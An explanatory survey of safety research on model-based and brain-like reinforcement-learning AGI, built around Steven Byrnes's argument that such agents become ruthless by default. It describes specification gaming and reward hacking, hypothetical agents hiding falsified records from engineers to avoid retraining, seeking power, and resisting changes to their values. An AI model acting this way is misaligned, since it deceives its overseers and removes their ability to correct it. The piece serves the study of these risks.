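# Safety research for brain-like and model-based reinforcement-learning AGI

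## What brain-like and model-based reinforcement-learning agents are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can learn and do nearly anything a capable person can, including things new to it. Most leading AI companies are working towards it with language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text. Some researchers expect it to come instead from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more reward. These researchers have in mind model-based RL agents, which also learn to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to compare plans before acting.

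A small part of AI safety research concerns how to build such agents without losing control of them. One of its main texts is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who has kept revising it through 2026. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future AGI that learns by the same principles as the human brain, and he considers those principles a form of model-based RL. The programmers of such an AGI will have to define its reward, and Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to define it so that the finished system cares whether people live or die.

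### The parts of the agent

The reward function is the code or circuit that scores what happens to an agent. In a video game, the reward might be the points on the screen. Some engineers instead minimize a cost function, which is the reward function with its sign reversed. Reward arrives only when something happens, and most of the moves that win a chess game earn none when the player makes them.

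The critic, also called the value function, is the learned part of the agent that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. A quiet chess position earns no reward, but a good critic rates it highly if positions like it tend to end in a win. The designer supplies the reward function, while the agent builds up the critic's estimates from experience, and those estimates can be wrong.

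The world model is the learned part that predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. The actor (or "policy") proposes or picks actions. The planner is usually a fixed search procedure that runs candidate action sequences through the world model and keeps the ones that score best. "Model-free" RL agents, which are also common, have no planner. They have an actor and often a critic, and they act on learned habit without predicting the results of their actions.

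### One decision, step by step

The agent first perceives: it turns a camera image or a board position into an internal state, a list of numbers. Next it imagines. The actor suggests some actions, and the world model predicts the state and the reward that would follow each one, then the state and reward after that, for a handful of steps. Imagination has to stop somewhere, and where it stops the critic fills in the rest. The score of an imagined plan of $n$ steps is

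$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n V(s_n)$$

where the $r$ terms are predicted rewards, $V(s_n)$ is the critic's estimate for the last imagined state, and $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is comparing two plans of two steps each. Plan A yields a reward of 1 on each step and ends in a state that the critic values at 5, so its score is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.95. Plan B yields no reward on either step but ends in a state that the critic values at 8, so the agent picks it for its higher score of 0.81 × 8 = 6.48.

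It does so only because of the critic's estimate, since none of the predicted rewards favor B. The agent chooses B whenever the critic's estimate for B's last state is above about 7.35, so an overestimate of less than a tenth is enough to change the decision. Looking further ahead would make the agent rely less on the critic but more on the world model, whose small errors accumulate over imagined sequences. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how this accumulation biases the agent's decisions, a problem known as model exploitation. A planner searches for plans with high scores, and a plan can score high because the model is wrong about it.

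The agent then typically carries out only the first step of the winning plan, observes the result and plans again. In the last stage, the update, training adjusts the world model slightly towards what happened and the actor towards actions that scored well. It corrects the critic by a rule called temporal-difference learning, under which the estimate for a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the agent follows B to its end, receives a reward of 2 there and moves to a state that the critic values at 4. The estimate of 8 should have been 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. If training moves the estimate only halfway, to 6.8, B's score falls to about 5.51 and the agent picks A next time.

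The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this rule is refined in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience. At every imagined step, the target blends the critic's estimate with the longer run of imagined rewards, in proportions the designer sets. The designer also sets the discount, which determines how much distant rewards count. At a discount of 0.9, a reward 28 steps away counts for about 5 percent of its value. At 0.997, the setting in the latest Dreamer, a reward about 1,000 steps away counts for the same percentage.

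Much of the safety debate is about which parts of this loop can produce a bad motive. The reward function can do so if it rewards behavior its author did not intend (specification gaming). The critic and actor can also learn a wrong goal if it earned the same reward in training as the right one (goal misgeneralization).

### MuZero, Newt and how much the planning matters

The classic agent of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero learned a model of each game from play, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero had the rules built in. It used this model to simulate 800 lines of play before each move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record across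 57 Atari games, beating the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of them.

MuZero's designers trained its internal state to predict only the reward, the value and the move to play, so the state need not correspond to the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues remark that the agent can in effect invent whatever rules lead to the most accurate planning. This matters for safety because anyone who wants to write a safety rule about something in the world must first work out which numbers in the state represent it, and no person has assigned those numbers a meaning.

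MuZero learned each game separately. Newt, a more recent agent, learns 200 tasks at once, including walking, moving objects on a table and playing arcade games, each with an instruction in plain language. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) gave it a learned world model, a reward predictor, a critic and an actor, along with a planner that starts from the actor's suggestion and improves on it. They first trained all the learned parts on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task. When they then switched on the planner, the agent chose worse actions than the actor did alone. This instance of the two-plan problem arose because the critic was still inaccurate. They addressed it by keeping the planner close to the actor at first and gradually relaxing this constraint over the first 12 percent of training.

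An agent can also do its imagining during training, before it acts. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from recordings and practised inside its world model, without playing the game itself during training. Afterwards, its actor chose each action without a search. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this background planning and describes it as doing the work of planning during training so that the agent can decide quickly later.

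It is unclear whether planning is what makes these agents perform well. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model-free agent called MR.Q on Newt's own benchmark. MR.Q learns to predict the next state and reward solely to improve its internal representation of the situation, and it never plans. It equalled or beat Newt in all ten task domains, with less computation. A simpler agent without the predictive training also kept up with Newt in the four domains where the two were compared. Most of these runs lasted 10 million steps, compared with the 100 million Newt's developers had used, but MR.Q kept its lead in runs of up to 50 million. The tasks are simulated movement and simple games, which may need little foresight, so the result is weaker evidence about jobs such as running a company. If the most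 capable agents turn out to act without explicit plans, safety proposals that rely on checking a plan before the agent carries it out could not be applied to them.

### Why Byrnes puts the brain in this class

Byrnes uses "model-based RL" in a loose and literal sense. People have a model of the world, since they know that jumping into a lake will make them wet. They also learn by reinforcement, so a child who touches a hot stove rarely does it again. The model and reinforcement work together, because the child comes to think of touching the stove as bad and makes plans that avoid it.

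More specifically, he claims that the cortex serves as both actor and world model, producing a stream of thoughts, some of which are plans. The striatum, deeper in the brain, serves as the critic and estimates how good each thought is. He places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where evolution has hard-wired it to treat pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. A thought that scores well persists and can control the muscles, while one that scores badly is replaced by another.

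Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based RL, and it differs substantially from existing software. The brain compares many of its options one after another, whereas a software planner can score a large batch at once. Alongside the general critic, the brain has perhaps thousands of narrower predictors for events such as a sweet taste or a bout of crying. The hard-wired circuits can also overrule the critic, as when an animal short of salt seeks out a taste it has previously found unpleasant. Byrnes thinks that reward in the brain depends partly on what the animal is thinking, whereas textbook RL ties reward to states and actions.

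He concludes from this picture that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his notes on the 2026 revision, he argues that if MuZero's reward is always zero, it will produce random moves forever and never start pursuing justice. He adds that neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and social behaviour, and others that orchestrate aggression.

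The MuZero argument shows that an algorithm of this type needs a source of motivation, but not that the brain is such an algorithm. Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether it is. Byrnes holds that the cortex starts out more or less blank and learns its contents over a lifetime. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. If they are right, engineers who copied the brain's learning algorithm and innate drives would still be missing part of what makes people behave as they do. The safety problem exists in either case, because an engineered RL agent's source code has what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot" that someone has to fill.

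### How a language model differs

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing, then acts by producing the words it predicts. If it is trained on the letters of courteous clerks, it will answer a complaint courteously by default. A model-based RL agent could predict the clerk's reply just as well, but would send it only if that reply scored higher than the alternatives, which might include a lie. Byrnes attributes the relative docility of language models to this difference. He writes that their abilities come "overwhelmingly from imitation learning", and he expects brain-like AGI to lack the safety that imitation brings.

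By late 2026, RL is also an established part of language-model training. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* calls it vital for the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. RL still comes after imitation. In November 2025, Hansen and colleagues described the recipe as large-scale pretraining followed by "light RL", though "light" may already understate RL's share.

Some model-based reinforcement-learning agents also start by imitating. Newt first copies demonstrations from earlier RL agents, not from people, and Dreamer 4 learns to imitate recorded play before it practises in imagination. Systems that imitate and systems that pursue a score are better seen as ends of a range, and the safety question for any system is how much of its behaviour comes from copying and how much from pursuing a score.

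### Who is building such agents, and what might make them safe

Several prominent researchers have recently founded companies at the RL end of that range. They and others disagree about whether language models will reach AGI first. David Silver, who worked on MuZero, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London, which is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, started Oak Lab in Toronto in July with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Indian Express, they want agents that build world models and never stop learning, and both came from Keen Technologies, another company pursuing AGI. Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats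 ChatGPT*. The safety proposals for such agents differ mainly in which part of the agent they change. Byrnes wants a reward function that produces human-like social drives, while Silver and Sutton would let the reward function adapt to feedback from users. Another proposal is to wait until the agent has learned a suitable concept and then set its critic to value that concept. LeCun would add fixed cost terms, or guardrails, that rule out harmful plans whatever the task. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would leave the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask and to accept correction. Other researchers would limit how far ahead the agent may plan, or prevent the most capable long-term planners from being built.

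## The argument that such agents become ruthless, and its critics

All of these proposals respond to one worry, which Byrnes put in its bluntest form in July 2026. He argued that an AGI which chooses its actions by RL, or by searching over plans, will by default be ruthless. He does not mean that it will be cruel, or that it will want only one thing. An agent with a thousand different desires is ruthless in his sense if none of them is a desire for people to be well. The argument has four premises:

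1. Programmers write the reward function in code, and the computer runs what they wrote, not what they meant.
2. A capable RL or planning algorithm finds whatever behaviour scores best on that code, including behaviour that never occurred to the programmers.
3. Nobody knows how to write code about the real world whose maximization would turn out well for people.
4. Programmers currently correct bad behaviour when they see it, but this stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and prevent it.

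Byrnes calls this a strong tendency, not a certainty, and he thinks a solution probably exists. Some of the premises are better supported than others. The premise that the reward is written in code describes how engineers build these systems. Experiments support the claim about unforeseen behaviour, though mostly for weak agents in small environments. The claim that nobody can write a safe reward rests on a partial theorem and the failure of attempts so far. The claim about foresight is an extrapolation to agents much more capable than those in the experiments.

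### Scoring well without doing the task

The main evidence that search finds unforeseen behaviour is specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of cases in 2018 with *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which was meant for clear hacks, not merely clumsy solutions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues counted about 60 in *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, the designers of a boat-racing agent gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks, instead of finishing the race.

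In both cases the score was wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such cases from those where the score is reasonable but the environment has an exploitable flaw, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulated physics allowed it. Byrnes's own example is a program, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default.

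When an agent plans, the flaw it exploits can be in its world model. *Specification gaming examples in AI* also describes an agent that practised inside its own learned model of a game with fireball-throwing monsters. The agent found ways of moving that kept the modelled monsters from ever firing, and it could also move to make a fireball vanish as it began to form. This is an example of the model exploitation described earlier, which the agent found without anyone looking for it.

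Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss, so the same small mistake in a reward can matter more as agents improve. They also see no clear line between gaming a reward and being inventive. The kind of search that leads an agent to flip a Lego block instead of stacking it also produced AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go experts in 2016 and helped AlphaGo win the game.

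A list of anecdotes shows how many ways there are to game a reward, but not how often agents do it, because people submit only the failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls gaming a daily practical issue and gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Recent measurements come mostly from language models. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which further RL training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. Gaming also occurs after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models in eight kinds of work. In its customer-service example, a model sends the link for rating its service more often to friendly customers. Thaman's result fits Byrnes's view that RL pushes toward gaming. But those models had first learned to imitate people, so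 the result doesn't show how often an agent built by RL alone would cheat.

There is also a theorem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls the reward that a designer writes down a proxy for the true reward, which captures everything the designer cares about. Let $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ be the total proxy reward that a way of behaving $\pi$ can expect, and $J_R(\pi)$ the total true reward. The proxy is unhackable if, for every pair of behaviours,

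$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_R(\pi') \ge J_R(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises it can lower the true reward. A proxy that rewards only part of what matters can fail this test, even if it rewards that part correctly. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor and an unbroken vase but rewards only the clean floor. A robot that breaks the vase to clean one more tile raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. This happens because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions use different weights, some change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other. *SpecBench* summarizes the result as a proof that almost no proxy is unhackable.

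This only partly supports the third premise. The theorem shows that a harmful way to gain proxy reward nearly always exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. For rewards that govern action in the real world, Byrnes relies instead on a thought experiment, which is to imagine an agent ruthlessly maximizing any proposed reward. An agent rewarded when its supervisor presses an approve button, for example, could get more presses by kidnapping the supervisor's children than by being helpful. He regards other proposals, such as rewarding "flourishing", as too vague to criticize because nobody has said what the code would be.

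### Using a trained model as the reward

A good outcome is often easier to recognize than to define, so instead of writing the reward code by hand, an engineer might have people rate examples of good and bad behaviour, train a classifier on the ratings and use its output as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues list a case in which this failed. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping.

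Maximization creates a deeper difficulty that better evaluators would not remove. The more plans a planner compares, the more its choice depends on the evaluator's worst mistakes. A classifier that evaluates plans is reliable only on plans like its training examples. Suppose it scores plans out of 100, the best honest plan is worth 90, and it overrates one strange plan in a million by 60 points. An engineer who compares a hundred plans will almost certainly not encounter such an error. A planner that compares a billion strange plans will encounter about a thousand, and if one of those plans is worth 40, its score of 100 beats the honest plan's 90.

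Image classifiers show the effect. When researchers adjust an image's pixels to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows some object, they get bizarre patterns, or something like static if nothing forces neighbouring pixels to be similar. Byrnes also points to a 2022 experiment on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of their games. The opponent had learned to lure KataGo into serious blunders but did not play Go well.

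Developers of language models use trained reward models with some success, which Byrnes attributes in *Foom & Doom 2* to weak optimization. A penalty keeps the model close to the behaviour it learned by imitation, so the reward only affects which response it chooses among those it might have given anyway. If developers optimize much harder, the model starts to print nonsense, such as one word over and over, which is useless but harmless. An agent that gets all its abilities from RL has no imitated behaviour to stay close to. It would be incompetent without strong optimization, which would also make it good at pursuing whatever the reward model overrates. Engineers could penalize unfamiliar plans, but the reason to build such an agent is to get those plans, and Byrnes expects engineers to relax the penalty until the problem returns.

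He also objects that raters can penalize only the misdeeds they notice, which is a problem even if the classifier makes no strange errors. Their ratings therefore fit "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught doing bad things" equally well, and an agent following the second rule earns more reward whenever it can hide a misdeed.

Optimists might reply that the judge can improve along with the agent, inspect its internal reasoning and learn from each trick. Krakovna and colleagues agree that further feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a reward model. Byrnes doubts that a judge could keep up with an agent that keeps inventing new concepts. He compares such a judge to a language model trained on nothing written after 1930 that must evaluate the ethics of social-media accounts. The Go experiment does not settle this, because KataGo was not learning during the attack. It does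 show that being very good at a task does not protect an agent from a weaker opponent that searches for its mistakes.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization could still occur with a perfect reward function, because an agent acts on what it has learned from the reward and not on the reward itself. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The reward matched the intended goal exactly, giving 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

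The critic, like the actor, had failed to learn about the coin, but it had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Across 950 images from the game, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest just in front of the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor had instead learned to move right. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's error would do more damage in an agent that chooses plans by the critic's estimates.

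In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. Agents trained this way came to treat keys as a goal, not just a means of opening chests. When the researchers tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

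Fairly small changes to training prevented much of this. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level could handle coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin while practising on the changed levels, where it received no reward information.

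The usual fix requires training situations in which the right and wrong goals call for different behavior, and a designer may not know which situations those are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how common such situations need to be. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the agent may end up with the wrong goal. In their experiments with a simulated mouse in a maze, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the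 third.

They propose to choose training levels by the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best return possible on level $\theta$ and the return the agent gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. An automatic adversary that searches for high regret therefore keeps choosing those levels. The best version of the method was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. That version calculated the best possible return with a program that solved each maze, which no one could do for a task like running a company. When the adversary had to estimate the best return from the agent's own record, the method did worse than ordinary training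 in the game with keys and chests. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, and Byrnes denies that anyone can supply such a reward for the real world.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young tested whether wrong goals are at least predictable. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, then trained 96 of them on a second object. Next they had each agent choose between two objects, in 276 different pairings. For each agent, they used some of its choices to give every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward.

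Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze, where agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time when forced to pick between them. The wrong goal may be predictable within one set-up, but no simple rule about which feature matters more holds across both.

These experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. But they all use small model-free agents in simple games, and Byrnes himself thinks people overrate the problem for agents that never stop learning. After such an agent acts, the reward function corrects the critic's estimate of that action's value. *Foom & Doom 2* therefore limits the danger to irreversible actions, such as an agent rewriting its own reward function, and experiences the agent deliberately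 avoids, as a person may refuse to try an addictive drug for fear of coming to want it. Brown and Young's results are compatible with this, because their second stage no longer contained the first object and so nothing in it penalized the old preference.

### When the agent can foresee the fix

Programmers currently deal with both gamed rewards and wrong goals by noticing the bad behaviour, switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. They can always intervene after the agent acts, so they can patch one exploit after another until training works. Byrnes calls this controlling an agent, as opposed to aligning it. The five-in-a-row program's only goal was to win, and this was harmless only because the program could do nothing but place pieces on a board.

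An agent that plans in the real world can predict how its engineers will respond to its actions. For example, an agent that earns reward for recorded deliveries might start recording lost parcels as delivered. If the engineers find out, they will retrain it, and recorded deliveries will fall. If they do not, the count will stay high. The agent therefore prefers a plan that hides the false records from them. It reaches this preference by comparing outcomes, as it does for any other plan, without malice or fear of death. More money, more computing power and spare copies of itself would also help it keep the count high, and would help just as much if its goal were to prove theorems or cure a disease. Agents with different goals thus tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, which is called instrumental convergence.

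LeCun has long rejected the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. He thinks people seek power over one another because evolution shaped them as a social species, and that machines will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. The standard reply is the parcel agent, which has no drive to dominate but has a goal that more power would serve. This reply assumes an agent that cares only about outcomes. Byrnes accepts that an AGI could also care about how it achieves them, for instance by wanting to be honest, and he thinks such desires could survive in a very capable system. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes that mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish the danger. The disagreement with LeCun is therefore about whether designers can write an objective that rules out harmful means, as his guardrails are meant to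 do.

None of the RL agents in the experiments above understood that it had programmers, so the experiments did not test this premise. The nearest evidence is about how well AI models detect reward hacking. *SpecBench* cites a collection of 517 records of AI behaviour, covering 54 kinds of reward hacking, in which GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, detected only 63 percent of the hacks. A programmer who relied on such a reviewer would already miss more than a third of the hacks that need fixing.

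Early agents might still be too clumsy to hide their ruthlessness, which would give developers a warning. Byrnes grants this for the sake of argument but replies that developers could see the problem without knowing how to fix it. He says researchers have had ruthless RL agents to experiment on for decades and have not found a solution. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that knows only a game board cannot care about people under any reward function, so experiments on it could never have shown which rewards produce such care.

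### Whether agents want reward at all

Alex Turner objects to the common view that RL agents try to maximize their reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led up to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts trash in a bin. The thoughts that precede each press are about trash and bins, so those thoughts grow stronger. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, Turner sees no reason why it should want to press the button, since thoughts about the button have never led to reward.

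He rejects the reply that training selects agents for high reward, because evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people care about food, friends and love instead. He also says that the theorems proving RL converges on the best policy don't apply, because they assume an agent that tries everything, and such an agent would soon destroy itself in the real world.

Specification gaming does not refute this. The boat went in circles to hit green blocks, and nothing suggests that it wanted the reward signal itself. Turner has complained that "reward hacking" has come to mean both specification gaming and wanting reward itself. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

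Turner's argument is harder to defend for agents that plan. In 2023 he added a note saying that his essay concerns model-free methods that train an actor directly. A planner instead explicitly compares futures by the reward it predicts. The further ahead it looks, the less it relies on the critic, so a planner with a long horizon and an accurate model is pursuing something very close to reward. Turner has replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its learned evaluator, not from search on the reward itself, and that an evaluator may track something that merely accompanied reward in training. The CoinRun critic, which valued the wall and not the coin, is an example. *Two notions of a goal* adds that agents that keep learning are trained while they act, which makes it harder to separate what shaped them from what they now pursue.

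Byrnes's argument does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Turner's objection makes one kind of reward tampering less likely, but a robot that wants clean rooms and cares nothing for reward is still indifferent to people unless something in its training made it care about them. Turner expects such a robot to leave the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot wants, and it would then clean less. By the same reasoning, the robot would have a reason to stop its owners from changing what it wants. Turner's essay quotes a similar remark by Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably try to gain control of the button to protect its values.

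### Laws, markets and the human example

Some critics accept that AGIs may be callous but still expect them to behave well, because cooperating is in an agent's interest in a society of laws, contracts and reputations. Byrnes agrees that this will be true at first, but worries about what happens when it no longer is. In *Foom & Doom 2* he recalls an argument with Matthew Barnett, to whom he attributes the view that an agent with a selfish reason to follow norms in 95 percent of situations will also follow them in the other 5 percent. Byrnes thinks people believe this because most people sincerely want to fit in. An agent without that desire would follow norms only when doing so served its interests, and as AGIs became more numerous and capable, they would have more opportunities to take what they wanted.

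Laws restrain callous companies today partly because no company can overpower the state. The critics' case therefore depends on some power still being able to punish AGIs, while Byrnes's case depends on there being no such power. Neither side has experimental evidence about whether one will remain.

A variant of the objection holds that groups of sincerely kind AGIs would outcompete groups whose members betray one another, much as cooperation may have helped early humans. Byrnes answers that competition can favour kind AGIs only if somebody has built one. He also thinks AGIs could cooperate without kindness, by inspecting each other's code, working in teams of identical copies or jointly designing a successor to serve all their goals.

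Humans are a harder case for Byrnes, because he holds that the brain itself runs on RL and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to innate social drives that evolution gave people, which amount to a kind of reward function that no programmer has yet written. He argues that upbringing alone does not explain why most people lack ruthlessness, because some sociopaths grow up in loving families. If he is right about the brain, a reward function that produces concern for others already exists, and the third premise describes a gap in programmers' knowledge, not a limit on what RL can do.

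## Steven Byrnes's plan to give an agent human-like social drives

Byrnes proposes working out how the human reward function leads most people to care about one another, then giving an AGI a modified version of it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well, and that if people can't, no plan will help. He would modify the reward function because human drives also produce bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst.

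Byrnes imagines that a research group has built a brain-like AGI, which lies and cheats to earn reward. The programmers have noticed and ask him what reward function to write instead. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to halt AGI development worldwide have failed.

He thinks few researchers could help the group because few study the question. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he estimates that a 300-page textbook on RL spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Yet a learning algorithm that becomes superhuman at winning Othello would become superhuman at losing if it were rewarded for losing. Similarly, researchers who connect the brain with AI mostly study how rewards change the cortex and striatum, and hardly any study how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what is rewarding.

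### Two subsystems and unlabelled concepts

Byrnes groups the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum into a Learning Subsystem, which starts out with random connections. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the Steering Subsystem, which runs on rules specified by the genes. It supplies rewards, triggers innate reactions such as goosebumps, and does its own crude sensory processing. For example, an essay on the theory in Asterisk magazine describes how the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, detects faces, motion and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

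Genes cannot encode in advance what a particular cortex will learn. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, and on this theory the shame comes largely from a negative reward. But the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Those concepts exist only in the cortex, as unlabelled patterns of activity. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem from cognitive science. The programmers of an AGI would face it too, as they would with MuZero's unlabelled internal state.

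In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a solution in four steps, starting with a set of innate detectors. Some respond to dangers such as a skittering spider, and others to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of the detectors for human features can switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking about another person".

The second step extends these reactions to things the detectors cannot sense. It uses the brain's narrow predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one innate reaction from activity in the cortex. After a few encounters with spiders, the predictor for alarm has learned to respond to the cortical patterns that represent them, so just hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa can cause alarm. Similarly, thinking about an absent friend can switch on the person signal.

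Third, the brainstem controls attention so the predictors learn the right associations. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the alarm predictor might learn to associate alarm with the singer. The brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider. The predictor also stops learning whenever attention is on something imagined.

The last step lets the brain read another person's feelings. One of the predictors learns to associate the concept of feeling stressed with stress in the brain's own body, and it learns only while the brain is attending to that body. When the person signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second, so any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment tends to concern the person being thought about. If a colleague named Zoe looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active and the predictor's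 output indicates stress. Because the person signal is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat that output as being about Zoe, without the genes having to specify which neurons represent her.

On this account, innate drives can respond to what other people feel but not directly to what they see or think. The Steering Subsystem has signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but none for saxophones, so it can't respond directly when someone realizes that Zoe is looking at one.

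### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

The circuit then turns the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. In simplified form,

$$\text{reward} \approx f \times a \times p$$

where $p$ is the pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), $a$ is how important the encounter feels, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's pain is therefore unpleasant and an enemy's pain is pleasant. A boss and a neighbour may be equally annoyed, but the boss's annoyance hurts more because $a$ is larger. Byrnes thinks the real relationship is messier, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

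He claims that the same circuit makes people want approval. The person signal is especially strong when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about whoever they are greeting. People therefore collect many of these rewards when someone feels good about them in particular, and they come to want that. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

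| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friends to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

An AGI's programmers could leave out the bottom row by keeping $f$ positive. Byrnes does not expect an AGI without spite to be a pushover, because sympathy for a bully's victims is reason enough to oppose the bully. He is less sure that it would understand people, because the circuit uses the agent's own feelings to recognize other people's. An AGI that never felt spite might misread spiteful people, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter on the July notes doubts that the rows can be separated at all and expects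 a more capable system to resist the separation more strongly.

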